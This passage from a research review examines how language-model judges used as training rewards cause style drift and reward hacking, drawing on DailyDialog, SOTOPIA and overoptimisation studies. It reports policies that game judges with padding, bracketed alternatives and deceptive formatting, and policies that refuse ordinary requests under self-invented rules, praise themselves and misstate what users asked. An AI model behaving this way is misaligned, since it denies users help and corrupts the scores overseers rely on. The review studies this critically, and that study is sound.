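No single style scores well with every judge. The work of Cao and colleagues suggests that this is because judges identify much the same attributes in a text but weigh them differently. Even when two judges picked different winners, they agreed on which reply had more of a given attribute 86% of the time. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two replies about home workouts, although all of them rated the same reply as more specific. The direction of an agent's drift should therefore depend on which judge scores it.

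Most of these tests also differ from training because they ask a judge to choose between two single answers, whereas a judge in training usually scores one conversation at a time. A bonus can raise an answer's score without changing which answer the judge chooses. Lukassen and colleagues saw this in a newer kind of judge that returns a probability for each verdict instead of writing text. In four of their tests, the probability from a typical judge of this kind moved by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the prompts without changing the verdict. A count of changed verdicts would miss these shifts, but GRPO would respond to them if the probability served as the reward.

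### A biased judge or a demanding rubric?

A longer reply can earn a higher score because the rubric calls for more content. One of the prompts that Soumik tested has the judge rate "completeness", and a complete answer is often long. A judge that rewards length under such a rubric may be following its instructions.

Suppose careful people applied the same rubric to the same reply, and call their score H. The bonus then splits in two:

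$$S-Q=(S-H)+(H-Q)$$

The first bracket is the judge's bias, the difference between its score and the score people would give by following the same instructions. The second is the rubric's error, the difference between that human score and the one the developers would want. Suppose the developers would want a long-winded reply to get a 7, people following the rubric would give it an 8, and the judge gives it a 9. The bias and the rubric's error then add one point each. Training uses the sum, so it pushes the agent toward long-winded replies whichever error the extra points come from. But the two errors have to be removed separately, the first with a better judge and the second with a better rubric.

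Soumik's data partly separate the effect of length from that of content. Besides the padded answers, they include 25 pairs in which one answer was complete and the other cut short. All five judges preferred the complete answer in at least 88% of cases. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 therefore rewarded length only when it added content, as a rubric that values completeness should lead them to do. The other three judges also rewarded padding.

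A rubric can also contain conflicting instructions. Lukassen and colleagues used a prompt that instructs the judge to consider "depth" and "level of detail", and then to ignore length. These instructions are compatible for padded answers, because padding adds no detail, but they often conflict for an agent's real replies, where extra length can add detail. The score then depends on how the judge happens to weigh them.

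The SOTOPIA rubric raises the same problem for warmth, because it scores the relationship between the characters. If Donovan thanks Noah for his openness and the judge raises the relationship score, people following the rubric might raise it too. Anyone who finds the resulting agent cloying would then be objecting to the rubric, and testing the judge for bias would not reveal the problem.

### Farewells and heart reactions

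A reward can also favour a phrase that nobody asked for, merely because it tends to appear when a conversation has gone well. The clearest case comes from *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Meta trained a chatbot on its users' reactions. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can add a heart to a message, which they do for about one message in a thousand. The researchers used a million examples to train a reward model to predict the chance of a heart from the message and up to ten earlier turns. This reward model, which stayed fixed while the chatbot learned, was a model of users' behaviour and not a language-model judge with a rubric.

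People tend to add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, which is also when a chatbot says goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The reward model could learn this correlation even if the goodbyes didn't cause any of the hearts.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with rewards for helpfulness and safety. The versions differed only in how much the predicted hearts also counted toward the reward.

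| Weight on predicted hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Change in hearts from real users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72% | baseline |
| 0.1 | 2.0% | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | 2.8% | +28% |

Across three separately trained models, the rate of "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% as the weight increased. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, the model with the highest weight said goodbye after each message. Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and Han and colleagues describe their tone as more positive and "bubbly".

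Length differed from the baseline by only 1% in one model and 2% in the other. Han and colleagues had made sure in advance that the reward model's scores were only weakly related to length, so this result matches the optimum formula, which predicts that wording changes only where this raises the score.

The reward model succeeded in increasing hearts from real users by 28%. But scores from a separate helpfulness model fell as the weight on hearts increased. Hearts were a proxy for satisfaction, and a chatbot can collect more of them by ending conversations early, without becoming more useful.

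### When the score rises and quality falls

In the example with Donovan's two replies, the drift toward politeness cost nothing in quality. It becomes harmful when the replies with the largest bonus are also worse. Suppose an agent has three possible replies. A curt one has quality 5, a good one has quality 7, and the judge scores both correctly. A flattering one has quality 4, but the judge gives it 8. The formula then gives these results as the KL penalty weakens:

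| β | Curt | Good | Flattering | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 29% | 1% | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 23% | 70% | 7% | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| 0.67 | 10% | 78% | 12% | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 77% | 20% | 7.1 | 6.3 |
| 0.25 | 0% | 35% | 65% | 7.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 8.0 | 4.0 |

The judge's score rises with each row of the table. Quality also rises at first, then levels off and ends up below where it began. This pattern is typical of *overoptimisation*. A graph of a real training run would have the same shape, with the number of training steps or the distance from the starting model on the horizontal axis.

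A short calculation shows where the peak comes from. As 1/β increases, the average quality changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[Q]}{d(1/\beta)}=\mathrm{Cov}(Q,S)=\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Cov}(Q,B)$$

with all the terms computed over the replies the agent currently gives. Quality improves for as long as the better replies among these also tend to get the higher scores. At first the agent chooses mostly between curt and good replies, and on those the judge is right. Once the curt ones have gone, the choice is between good and flattering replies, and on those the judge is wrong. The judge has not changed at all. A check of the judge on conversations from the starting model would have been reassuring, since only one reply in a hundred was flattering.

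Real judges may do worse than this example suggests, because the size of their errors can change. Wang and colleagues explain in their survey of reward hacking that strong optimisation moves a policy toward kinds of text that were rare in the scorer's training data. The scorer has to judge such text mostly by surface signs of quality, so the bonus can grow as the agent drifts.

Drawing the curve for a real agent requires measuring its true quality at every stage of training, and getting that many ratings from people would cost too much. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a "gold" model in place of human raters. The gold model labels the data used to train a smaller scorer, the policy is trained on the smaller scorer's rewards, and the gold model's scores track the policy's real progress. The smaller scorer's reward kept rising after the gold score began to fall. Liu and colleagues used the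 same design in 2026 and found the same pattern with language-model judges that give a score without reasoning first. But the gold model is a stand-in for people and may share some of the smaller scorer's biases.

The curve also doesn't show drift that leaves quality unchanged. In the first example, the polite reply rose from 20% to 93% of the agent's answers while their average quality stayed at 7, so the curve would have been flat even with a perfect gold judge. Someone would have had to count how often the agent said thank you to notice the change.

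## What did controlled experiments find when models were trained against a judge?

Counting how often an agent says "thank you" can reveal drift that a judge's score misses. Another method is to choose a task where a real person's words are on record and check how close the model stays to them as it trains. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, by Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, uses such a task and is one of the most direct tests of how a judge's reward affects conversational English.

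The conversations come from DailyDialog, a collection of short everyday exchanges between two people. The model reads a conversation up to some point and writes what the next speaker will say. Gandhi and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model with 3 billion parameters, in four ways.

Two of the copies learned from a judge, which was the same 3B model with its parameters frozen. One copy replied directly, and the other wrote out some reasoning first. The judge compared each reply with the person's actual reply and scored it on semantic similarity (whether the two meant the same thing) and information completeness (whether the model's reply contained what the person's did). Each copy produced 16 replies per conversation, and training ran for 800 steps. No private code could form, because only the copy being trained was learning and recorded text took the place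 of a partner.

The other two copies were trained without a judge. One received ordinary supervised training, which makes the recorded human replies more probable. The other reasoned before replying, and its reward depended on how probable the recorded human reply became after that reasoning.

The judge's reward rose throughout training, to about 1.4 for the copy that replied straight away and about 1.8 for the copy that reasoned. Anyone watching only the reward would have concluded that the training worked, and worked better with reasoning.

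### The probability of what people really said

Gandhi and colleagues also tracked a number that the judge had no part in. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), so it assigns a probability to any reply, including replies it would never write itself. They took the reply the person really gave and computed its log-probability:

$$\ell(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y^{*}|}\ln \pi(y^{*}\mid x)\right]$$

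Here x is the conversation so far, y* is the real reply, and |y*| is its length in tokens. A value of 0 would mean that the model predicted every token with certainty, and lower values mean that it gave the real reply's tokens lower probability. The published figures almost certainly include the division by length. Without it, the best figure, −1.24, would mean that the model typically gave a 29% chance to a stranger's exact reply, which is implausibly high.

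This quantity is closely tied to Sullivan and Koller's definition of language drift, which nobody can compute. Their KL distance splits into two terms:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=-H(P^{\mathrm{HL}})-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P^{\mathrm{HL}}}\left[\ln\pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

H is the entropy of human language, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Its value is unknown, but it is the same for every policy, so it cancels when two policies are compared. The remaining term is the negative log-probability of human replies. If that log-probability falls by 0.84 per token during training, drift has risen by roughly 0.84 per token, at least for conversations of this kind. We can therefore use recorded replies to estimate how much drift the training added, but not how much a policy has drifted in total.

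| Training | Judge reward reached | Mean log-probability of real replies | Typical probability per token | Wins against real replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | −3.56 | 2.8% | 36.5% |
| Judge, no reasoning | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Judge, with reasoning | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0.004% | 0% |
| Supervised | | −1.72 | 18% | 47.25% |
| Reasoning rewarded by likelihood | | −1.24 | 29% | 49.75% |

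The fourth column is the exponential of the third. Both judge-trained copies moved away from human language, and the one with the higher reward moved much further. Over a reply of ten tokens, even the smaller fall of 0.84 per token makes the person's exact words about 4,400 times less likely than before training.

The −10.2 may overstate the drift. A model that reasons first can reach the same reply by many lines of reasoning, and a fair figure would average the reply's probability over all of them before taking the logarithm. Gandhi and colleagues may instead have averaged the logarithms, as their training objective does, which would exaggerate the drift by an unknown amount. The direction of the drift is hardly in doubt, though, given what people thought of the replies.

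Log-probability also falls when a policy becomes repetitive, even if every reply sounds natural, so someone had to read the replies to find out whether they had become strange.

Two annotators did. For each model they saw 100 conversations, each with the real next line and the model's line in random order, and picked the more appropriate one or declared a tie. A perfect imitator would win 50% of the time. The starting model won 36.5%, so it was already passable. Supervised training raised this to 47.25%, and the likelihood reward to 49.75%. Neither judge-trained model won at all. (The odd quarters in these percentages suggest that a tie counted as half a win. If so, the judge-trained models never managed a tie either.)

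With about 200 verdicts per model, the standard error is around 3.5 points. The 2.5-point difference between the two best models could easily be chance, and even the gain from supervised training is only about two standard errors. The fall from 36.5% to zero is far too large to be chance.

### Monologues, affirmations and brackets

Gandhi and colleagues report that the judge-trained models' replies became far too long, reaffirmed details that both speakers already knew, and asked unnecessary clarifying questions. Some replies repeated recent turns word for word. Others used brackets to fit several alternative replies into one turn.

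They print one example from each model. The model without reasoning delivers a monologue where it should take one short turn, wandering through side worries and repeating points. The reasoning model agrees repeatedly and is elaborately courteous, but doesn't engage with what the other speaker has just said. This second example closely resembles the evaluator-pleasing style that people complain about in chatbots, although the model was trained against a judge whose two criteria don't mention politeness.

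Nobody counted these habits, and the log-probabilities and win rates measure only their combined effect, so it is unknown how much of the damage came from length and how much from the affirmations. Length alone could explain the missing wins, since a monologue is easy to spot next to a one-line remark. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would have noticed a subtler drift, such as one extra thank-you per reply.

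The researchers tried to stop this by filtering out some of the simpler tricks and adding a reward based on length, but other tricks took their place. This is to be expected if the judge's score combines quality with a bonus for features the judge overrates. A length reward removes the bonus for only one feature, so the policy still gains from the others.

Gandhi and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that removes the original's tendency to penalize low-scoring replies less when they are long. That tendency therefore can't explain the longer replies either, so replies must have grown longer because the judge gave longer ones higher scores.

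*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports similar habits in a model that coaches people through coping techniques and learns from a preference reward model. At training step 117, the system created a penalty for restating the person's message in denser, more clinical language. It added penalties for asides between dashes at step 152, unprompted explanations of why a technique works at step 162, and repeated reassurance that the person needn't do it perfectly at step 182. These steps show when each penalty was created, not when the habit began, so they don't prove that suppressing one habit led to the next. The overlap with the DailyDialog list is still striking because the task and the type of scorer were different.

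*Echo-N1* (2025) trained a dialogue policy using a leading language model as the judge. The judge classified each reply as human-sounding or machine-sounding, and the policy was rewarded when its reply was classified as human. The reward kept going up while the replies became strange. The researchers had already found that top models are poor at telling a human tone from a machine's, so a policy trained on these classifications could exploit the judge's mistakes.

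### Why scoring the content changed the style

Gandhi and colleagues had considered having the judge score style. They compared human ratings of 50 samples on four criteria with ratings from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest judge they tried, after a good deal of work on its prompts.

| Criterion | Correlation between Claude Opus 4.5 and people | Used as reward |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | 0.34 | No |
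| Style | 0.35 | No |
| Semantic similarity | above 0.5 | Yes |
| Information completeness | above 0.5 | Yes |

They sensibly kept the two criteria on which the judge agreed better with people, although the difference is uncertain with only 50 samples. A correlation of 0.34 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.56. But this choice left style without any direct reward, so any wording that raised the two content scores could spread, limited only by the KL penalty.

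The 3B model supplied the reward because Claude Opus 4.5 was too expensive. The justification was that the two models' scores correlated at above 0.5 on 100 samples, but this is weak evidence that the 3B model agrees with people. If its scores correlate at 0.5 with those of Claude Opus 4.5, and those correlate at 0.5 with human scores, the 3B model's correlation with human scores could be anything from −0.5 to 1. It was probably positive, but much of the variation in the 3B model's scores was unrelated to variation in human scores.

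A better judge would not have removed the whole problem, because the reward itself favours replies that no person would give. In a made-up case, a friend mentions that her cat has run away and that she still hopes it will come back. 40% of people would say they hope so too, 35% would ask whether she might get another pet, and 25% would offer to help look. A flawless judge gives 1 point if the model's reply contains what the person replying to her really said, and 0 if it doesn't.

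| What the model does | Average score | Log-probability of the human reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gives each reply as often as people do | 0.35 | −1.08 |
| Gives the most common reply 90% of the time and each of the others 5% | 0.39 | −1.84 |
| Gives all three replies at once 90% of the time, otherwise behaves like people | 0.93 | −3.38 |

(Each reply here counts as a single choice, so the logarithms are per reply, not per token.) The model that talks exactly like people gets the lowest score. The policy has no information about which of the three replies the person gave, so it is safest to say everything. Completeness, taken literally, measures what a reply leaves out but not what it adds. The similarity score presumably discourages additions, but evidently not enough to offset this.

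The bracketed alternatives look like exactly this strategy, and the monologues may be a looser version of it. To that extent the rubric caused the problem, since careful people applying its completeness criterion would also have to reward the overstuffed reply. But the training judge contributed too. Gandhi and colleagues found that all the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which had supplied none of the training reward. If the rubric were the only cause, the tricks should have worked as well on any judge that followed it.

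### Rewarding the likelihood of human words

The best model in the experiment also learned by reinforcement, but nothing ever scored its replies. It writes some reasoning z, and the reward is the log-probability that it then assigns to the reply the person really gave. Gandhi and colleagues derive this reward by treating the reasoning as a hidden step on the way to the reply:

$$\ln\pi(y^{*}\mid x)=\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\pi(y^{*}\mid x,z)\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\ln\pi(y^{*}\mid x,z)\right]$$

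The goal is to increase the left side, the overall probability of the human reply, but computing it would require summing over every possible line of reasoning. The right side can be estimated from a few samples. It never exceeds the left side, so increasing it raises a lower bound on that probability.

Working out the gradient of the right side gives two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\ln\pi(y^{*}\mid x,z)\,\nabla\ln\pi(z\mid x)\;+\;\nabla\ln\pi(y^{*}\mid x,z)\right]$$

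One part is reinforcement learning on the reasoning, which makes a line of thought more common if it led the model to assign the real reply a high probability. The other is supervised learning on the reply, given that reasoning.

The reward depends on words a person wrote before training began, so the policy cannot raise it by making a reply longer or warmer. The policy maximises the average log-probability of human replies by matching the human distribution, shown in the first row of the table above. With a judge, the average score is highest when the policy concentrates on whichever reply scores best, even if a person would rarely say it.

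Whether reasoning helped depended on the reward. When models were trained against the judge, reasoning raised the judge's score by 0.4 but lowered the log-probability of human replies from −4.4 to −10.2. When they were trained on the likelihood reward, the log-probability was −1.24 with reasoning, compared with −1.72 for supervised training without it. Reasoning seems to make a policy better at whatever is rewarded.

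Two printed examples show how the models' replies differed. In one conversation a child is ill, and the real mother says she had better take the child to the doctor. The reasoning model offers to call the doctor and stay at home, while the supervised model suggests that the child go to the doctor, apparently alone. In the other, about a lost cat, the supervised model asks where the cat went, although an earlier turn had already covered this, while the reasoning model sympathises and mentions a cat of its own. Two selected examples are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the numerical results.

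The judge-trained models had a KL penalty, which discouraged them from drifting away from a starting model whose language wasn't especially human. The likelihood-trained model had no KL penalty, because a stronger penalty made its training collapse, and it ended up closest to human language.

### How much depends on the set-up

The experiment has several limits. The judge was very small by present standards, the conversations came from one narrow dataset, and two annotators made all the human judgments. The judge and policy were copies of the same model, so a bias toward familiar wording might have added to the drift. It is also unclear how strongly the KL penalty constrained the judge-trained models, because the coefficient in the main text differs from the 0.01 in the appendix.

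A later experiment shows that training on a judge does not always produce a model that loses every comparison. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter user simulator to write a particular person's next message to a chatbot or in a Reddit thread, given some of that person's earlier messages. One version learned from a judge that scored similarity to the real message, much as in the DailyDialog experiment. Another learned from a judge that saw both the real message and the simulator's and rated which one the person had written. In both cases, only the simulator was trained.

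The researchers then recruited 360 people to guess which of two messages was real, and collected 600 guesses for each version on each dataset. The table shows how often people picked the model's message.

| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 49% | 41% |
| Judge scores similarity | 50% | 52% |
| Judge guesses which message is real | 57% | 50% |

The margins of error are 5 or 6 points, so most of these models were about as convincing as the real person.

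Several things had changed at once. The judge had 397 billion parameters instead of 3 billion. Both judge-trained versions began with supervised training on real messages, so they sounded human before the judge scored anything. The similarity rubric marked down unsupported additions, which reduces the reward for saying everything at once. Messages much longer or shorter than the real one also received a penalty. Wang and colleagues did not remove these safeguards one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered most.

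In preliminary runs, the simulator learned to write messages that the judge rated as more human than real ones, so the final reward stops rising at 5 on the judge's 7-point scale. The 57% on chat might be a weaker form of the same effect. A perfect copy would fool people half the time, and a model that does better than that is presumably writing the way people expect a human to sound.

The study also tested a version trained on the likelihood reward, which did worse than both judge-trained versions when another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, evaluated them. But this was not the full likelihood method, because Wang and colleagues had dropped the supervised half of the gradient to make training more stable. They also left this version out of the test with people because of its poor result in the language-model evaluation. It is still unknown whether people would rate a model trained with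 the full method above one trained against a well-guarded judge.

### What happens with a stronger judge

If the tricks that fooled a 3B judge work less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger judge seems like the natural remedy. Liu and colleagues have tested that idea the most thoroughly. Their policy writes one reply to a single instruction, such as a request for a short essay, so the study does not cover conversation between agents. It is still relevant because it varies the judge while keeping the rest of the training much the same.

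OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b served as the gold-standard judge. It rated about 164,000 replies from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller judges, Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce those ratings. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others were trained on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The researchers then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these fixed judges for up to 1,200 steps, and gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' replies to 1,000 new instructions.

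Judges that didn't reason produced the usual overoptimisation curve: most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their scores from the gold model fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but no judge size prevented it. KL penalties of four strengths, up to 0.1, made no real difference, and neither did rubrics that the gold model wrote for each instruction.

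Reasoning judges seemed to solve the problem. The gold score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply, along with the training judge's score, as if the policy had learned to write well.

When the researchers read the replies, they found the policy refusing ordinary requests, justifying each refusal with a rule it had made up, and then praising its own conduct. They inspected 100 replies from the policy built on Llama 3.1 8B and found this approach throughout. The gold model scored such replies highly. The judging prompt already included a warning against text crafted to win a high score, and rewriting it several times to target this trick didn't help.

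The same tactics also worked on other judges. In Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compares a model's replies with those of a baseline model. This small Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing questions, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the harder technical questions. Another policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of replies, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical questions by similar means, including misleading claims about what the user had asked for. Policies built on Qwen models scored much lower on this benchmark, so the result depends on the policy as well as the judge.

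The judges that failed were not simply the less accurate ones. The agreement figures below are Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold model | Gold score of the policies it trained |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with special rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
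| 8B, reasoning, but not taught the gold model's reasoning | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, taught the gold model's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising, through the refusals in the Llama policy |
| 8B, reasoning, taught the gold model's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Policies trained against the judge with the highest agreement collapsed, while the policy trained against the 4B judge, which had nearly the lowest agreement, came close to o3. Agreement on a fixed sample of replies did not predict what would happen once a policy was optimized for high scores. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, reported a similar result for mathematics answers. Policies exploited the more accurate of two judges more often, because the first flaw a policy finds is one that it already tends to produce by chance and that the judge accepts.

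Liu and colleagues interpret the last two rows as evidence that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning is valuable. But a small judge trained to reason like the gold model may also have learned its errors, in which case a policy that exploits those errors would score well with both. Shared training can't fully explain the results, though, because GPT-4.1 had no part in it and still overrated the policy's responses.

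Either way, the rising gold curve was not evidence of quality. Weak judges produced policies that scored well only with the judge they were trained against, so a second judge can expose them. Stronger judges produced policies that scored well with several judges, and the reason became clear only when a person read the replies. Stronger judges changed the form of the exploitation but didn't stop it. This also makes the Claude Opus 4.5 result less reassuring, because the DailyDialog policies had trained for 800 steps against a 3B model and never against Claude.

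The refusals also fail at the task, so they are not a drift in style in the usual sense. The self-praise is closer to the needless affirmations in DailyDialog, because both appear as a result of how a judge scores them and neither helps the person in the conversation. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that a single policy trained directly on a language model's rewards learned to hack the judge in every set-up tested.

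Formatting alone can lead a judge to accept wrong answers. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a model trained on factual questions with a language-model judge. Its accuracy appeared to jump when GPT-4o graded it, but only 6.7% of the answers GPT-4o marked correct contained the right answer. The model had learned to use headings, bullet points, bold type and sections labelled as key context, and GPT-4o tended to pass wrong answers formatted this way. The researchers later replaced the training judge with a simpler one, and the formatting pattern did not return. GPT-4o had shown the weakest preference for markdown of the five judges Soumik tested, so a check before training would have made it look like the safe choice.

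## Do agents trained in social simulations get better, or only score better?

Most of the experiments so far trained a model to write a single reply. SOTOPIA agents hold whole conversations, and some of the researchers who trained them also had people score those conversations. This makes it possible to measure the *judge–human gap*, which is the judge's average score minus the average score people give the same conversations on the same scale. Both averages should rise if an agent improves, but the gap should widen if it only learns what the judge likes.

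*SOTOPIA-π* reported such figures in 2024, for models now several generations old. Mistral-7B, a small open model, first learned to imitate highly rated conversations in which GPT-4 played both sides, on 100 social tasks (*behaviour cloning*). The resulting model then learned from the 20% of its own conversations that GPT-4 scored highest for goal completion (*self-reinforcement*).

In the test, each agent talked to a fixed GPT-3.5 partner in SOTOPIA's 14 hardest scenarios. GPT-4 and human raters scored goal completion in 28 conversations per agent.

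| Agent | GPT-4's score | People's score | Judge–human gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Cloning only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Cloning, then self-reinforcement | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 as the agent | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

GPT-4 rated the best trained agent almost as highly as itself, but human raters scored the agent a full point below GPT-4. Human raters did see an improvement of 1.40 points over the untrained model, compared with 2.46 points in GPT-4's ratings. So the agent got better, but a little under half of the improvement in GPT-4's ratings did not appear in the human ratings.

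The samples are small. The improvement in human ratings narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059), and the test statistic implies a standard error of about 0.7. The gap grew by 1.06 points, which is about two standard errors by a rough calculation from the same spread. GPT-4 also gave the best agent only 5.34 on a larger set of 140 conversations. The direction of the trend is believable, but the exact sizes are not very reliable.

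### Where the gap came from

Self-reinforcement is the step most like reinforcement learning, but it added only 0.28 points to the gap when applied to the untrained model and 0.15 when applied to the clone. Imitating GPT-4 added 0.91. Perhaps a small model picks up GPT-4's manner more easily than its bargaining skill, and GPT-4 rewards that manner when judging. This can't fully explain the clone's gap, because GPT-4's own agent presumably has the same manner, and its gap is only half as large.

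The partner's scores offer another clue. People also rated how well GPT-3.5 did in these conversations:

| Agent | Agent's goal score from people | GPT-3.5's goal score from people |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 2.89 | 2.98 |
| Cloning only | 3.55 | 4.86 |
| Cloning, then self-reinforcement | 4.29 | 5.55 |
| GPT-4 as the agent | 5.25 | 3.64 |

Training the agent helped its partner more than it helped the agent. The researchers take this as a sign that the two sides reach agreement more often, which seems likely. But the agent could also have learned to give in politely, with GPT-4 still crediting it with reaching its goal because the conversation was so friendly. The agent run by GPT-4, by contrast, did much better than its partner.

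The average gap across all seven SOTOPIA dimensions barely changed, from 0.84 for the untrained model to 0.85 for the best agent. The gap shrank for believability (from 3.00 to 1.91) and grew for goal completion, the only dimension the researchers had used to select training conversations. One would expect this pattern from reward hacking, but the gap also grew for knowledge, from 1.52 to 2.34, even though knowledge wasn't used for selection.

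On the relationship dimension, people rated the best agent slightly higher than GPT-4 did, at 1.27 against 1.07. If GPT-4 overrated the agent's warmth, it did so in the goal score, not in the relationship score, which is meant to capture warmth. *SOTOPIA-π* doesn't report utterance lengths or counts of polite phrases, so the gap between GPT-4's and people's goal scores can't by itself show what GPT-4 overrated.

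### How SOTOPIA-RL trains an agent

A year later, Yu and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, moved from imitation to reinforcement learning. They first trained their agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, to imitate GPT-4o's conversations with itself. They then trained it with the reward model described earlier, which predicts the scores GPT-4o gives each utterance in hindsight.

GPT-4o is instructed to base these marks on how critical an utterance was and to ignore how good it was. For the goal dimension, an utterance counts as effective if the other agent responded positively, and as ineffective if the response was negative or neutral. Agreeable remarks tend to draw positive responses, so these instructions could favour them even if the judge is unbiased. When four people marked the utterances in 20 conversations, their marks correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.64 to 0.77, and with one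 another's at 0.72 to 0.93.

Yu and colleagues rescale the goal, relationship and knowledge labels separately to run from 0 to 1, then average them. If they rescale within each conversation, as their notation suggests, the conversation's overall score cancels out. The best utterance in a failed negotiation would then score as high as the best one in a successful negotiation.

The policy trains with a single-turn form of GRPO. Given a conversation up to one of the agent's turns, the policy writes 16 candidate utterances, and the reward model scores them. No partner answers the candidates or learns from them, so the speakers cannot develop a private code.

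This design encourages the agent to do several things in each turn. An utterance's reward is the average of its scores on three qualities, with no penalty for length, so a high-scoring utterance advances the goal, tends the friendship and supplies some information all at once. Because each update covers a single turn, the agent gains no reward by saving a point for the next one. Yu and colleagues present one such utterance as a success. Two friends are camping on a cold night, and Naomi wants Sophia to share the only blanket. In one turn, Naomi sympathises, explains that she can keep warm by the fire, and asks to share the blanket.

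Their ablations show how much each part of the reward matters. All of these agents talked to the clone on the hard scenarios, and GPT-4o judged the conversations.

| Reward used in training | Goal score from GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| None (the clone) | 6.76 |
| Goal, with equal credit for every utterance | 5.61 |
| Goal, with credit by utterance | 7.21 |
| Relationship only | 7.24 |
| Knowledge only | 6.93 |
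| Goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 |
| The same three plus believability | 6.30 |

Crediting each utterance separately matters, since giving them all equal credit left the agent worse than the clone. Hindsight matters too. The full method scored only 6.69 when GPT-4o rated each utterance without seeing what followed.

The agent trained only on relationship labels scored as well on the goal as the agent trained on the goal itself. Rapport may help an agent get its way, or GPT-4o may give higher goal scores to conversations that read warmly. Human ratings of this agent could have helped distinguish these explanations, but Yu and colleagues collected none.

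Adding believability to the reward lowered the goal score by 1.51 points. Yu and colleagues suspect that it interfered with the reward model, and they left it out. But SOTOPIA's rubric covers needless repetition and excessive politeness under believability, so the most successful version's reward included no check for either.

The benefit of combining dimensions is also sensitive to how they are weighted. Doubling the weight of any one of the three lowered the score to between 7.05 and 7.41, about the same as the goal-only agent's.

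### The case against reward hacking

Yu and colleagues argue that their agent's gains are real. They define reward hacking as producing gains that depend on one evaluator or one partner, or that don't carry over to people. They check for all three, and their best evidence comes from swapping evaluators.

| Evaluator | Clone | Goal-only agent | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, which supplied the labels | 6.76 | 7.21 | 7.81 |
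| GPT-4 | 6.76 | 7.35 | 8.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.06 | 6.49 | 7.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.83 | 7.05 | 7.75 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.19 | 7.49 | 8.05 |

The last four are *held-out judges*, which supplied none of the training reward. Their scores rose by an average of 1.14 points from the clone to the full method, while GPT-4o's rose by 1.05. If the agent had mostly learned preferences specific to GPT-4o, the held-out judges' scores should have risen less than GPT-4o's. The agent could still be exploiting preferences that all five judges share. The self-praising refusals that Liu and colleagues found also did well with GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training that produced them.

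The partner swap is weaker evidence. The full method beat the clone with all five partners, but the margin ranged from 0.17 to 1.48 points. The smallest gain came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the partner, where the average over all seven dimensions fell slightly, from 3.35 to 3.24. Two reported scores for the same agent with the same partner and judge differ by 0.22 (7.17 and 7.39), so a gain of 0.17 is negligible. More importantly, GPT-4o scored all of these conversations, so changing the partner can reveal that an agent has overfitted to its old partner but not that it has overfitted to its judge.

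Yu and colleagues also point out that their agent outscores GPT-4o, 7.17 to 6.97, when each talks to GPT-4o on the hard scenarios. They argue that an agent that merely imitated GPT-4o could at best equal it. This does suggest that the agent learned something beyond imitation, but because GPT-4o gave both scores, the agent may have learned only to produce dialogue that GPT-4o rates highly.

The safety checks compare the agent with the clone on two public tests. With ordinary instructions, the share of prompts that led to a toxic continuation fell from 0.78 to 0.50, and accuracy on moral questions stayed at 0.86. The drop in toxicity is reassuring, but a long-winded or ingratiating agent would pass both tests.

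On SOTOPIA's own scale for keeping secrets, where 0 is perfect, the full method scored worse than the clone over all 90 scenarios (−0.61 compared with −0.09).

### The judge's score rose and people's barely moved

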